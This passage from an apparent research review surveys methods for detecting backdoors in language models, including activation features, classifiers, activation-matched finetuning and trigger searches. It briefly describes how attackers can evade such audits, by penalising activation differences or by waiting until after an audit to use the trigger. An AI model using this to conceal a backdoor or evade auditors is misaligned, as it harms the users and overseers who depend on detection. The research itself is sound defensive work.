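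Changing these features also affected four other backdoors. Suppressing one feature cut the success rate by 96% for a backdoor that made the model misjudge film reviews, and by 79% for one that made it give harmful advice when the prompt named a particular country. The effect was much weaker on a backdoor inserted by directly editing the model's parameters. Fine-tuning can shift features even without a backdoor, so a third copy of the model, fine-tuned on clean data, would be a useful control.

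The shared features were less successful as a detector. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on the harmful-compliance backdoor alone and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models. If the scores of triggered and untriggered prompts follow bell curves of equal width, then at an AUROC of 0.8, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of untriggered prompts would catch only about 13% of triggered ones. Mahmoud and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate at any threshold.

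Other work suggests that the features that detect a trigger can differ from those that control its effect. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models in which a fixed trigger switched the output from English to French or German. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but changing those features did not always change the language.

None of these three studies used poisoned preference labels, but *Watch the Weights* (2025) did, in a case study of the fifth contest chatbot. The case study illustrates how difficult it is to detect such a backdoor from activations. It compared 313 harmful requests with 313 similarly worded harmless ones, and noted that real prompts would be more varied and so harder to tell apart.

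All of these detectors also need a triggered prompt to examine, so they have nothing to flag during an audit if the attacker waits until afterwards to use the trigger. A company could run a detector on live traffic, where the false-alarm rate matters most because nearly all prompts contain no trigger.

### Searching for a meaning

When the trigger is a subject or a tone, Microsoft's scanner may have no repeated phrase to extract. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) checked one of their own backdoored models and found only weak evidence that it had memorised its poisoned examples. Their alternative to the scanner looks for subjects on which a suspect model processes prompts unusually.

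One method starts with a public model that is assumed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not the backdoor. The method then runs both models on 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects and ranks the groups by how much the two models' activations differ.

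In one test, the backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter and prompts expressing obsession with other fictional worlds both ranked near the top, although neither activates the backdoor. Another model promoted wealth redistribution only when a user both claimed to work for the US government and asked about policy. Its highest-ranking groups covered both parts of the trigger. An auditor could therefore get clues to a meaning-based trigger without using it.

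The test was somewhat easier than a real audit because the researchers had specified a few subjects close to the triggers, although the language model that wrote the 518 groups didn't know what the triggers were. The researchers planted these meaning-based backdoors with SFT, not preference labels.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the third and fifth contest chatbots, which they describe as trained with DPO, although the contest report describes RLHF. The method could not recover the triggers, but requests for help with terrorism, explosives, cyberattacks and identity theft were all among the five highest-ranking groups. They take this as a clear sign that someone tampered with the chatbots' refusals.

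That conclusion needs another control. The public model had gone through different safety training, so it would probably have processed harmful requests differently from the contest chatbots even without the poisoning. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal way to separate the two causes. Repeating the comparison with a chatbot trained on the unpoisoned HH data would show how much of the difference comes from the backdoor.

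The method also has no false-alarm rate in the usual sense, because it produces a ranking for every model, even a clean one. Someone must then investigate the top-ranked groups. AI auditors could do this work, but they might produce many false leads, as only 4.5% of the cases Zhang's auditors flagged were real.

An attacker who knows about the method can weaken the signal, but the backdoor becomes less reliable. Haselhorst and colleagues retrained the Harry Potter model with a penalty for differing from the clean model. In one version, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, but the backdoor worked on only 48% of triggered prompts. An attacker who can try repeatedly might accept that success rate.

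Knowing the bad behaviour in advance can help find the trigger, but so far only in simple cases. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for changes to a model's activations that would make it give the bad response to ordinary prompts. They then checked which sparse autoencoder features those changes resembled, hoping the features would describe the trigger.

This method identified the trigger in three models that each gave a fixed reply to certain subjects, such as fruit. In one case, the person searching knew only the reply and worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language. The method failed on a model that had learned the false claim that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas. It found activation changes that made the model warn about bananas, but none that pointed to peanuts.

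This resembles the outcome of the Trojan Detection Challenge, except that the search was over activations instead of strings. The search found a different way to produce the behaviour from the one training had created. The problem could be worse for a backdoor in safety training, since many internal changes might stop a model from refusing, and most of them would be unrelated to the trigger.
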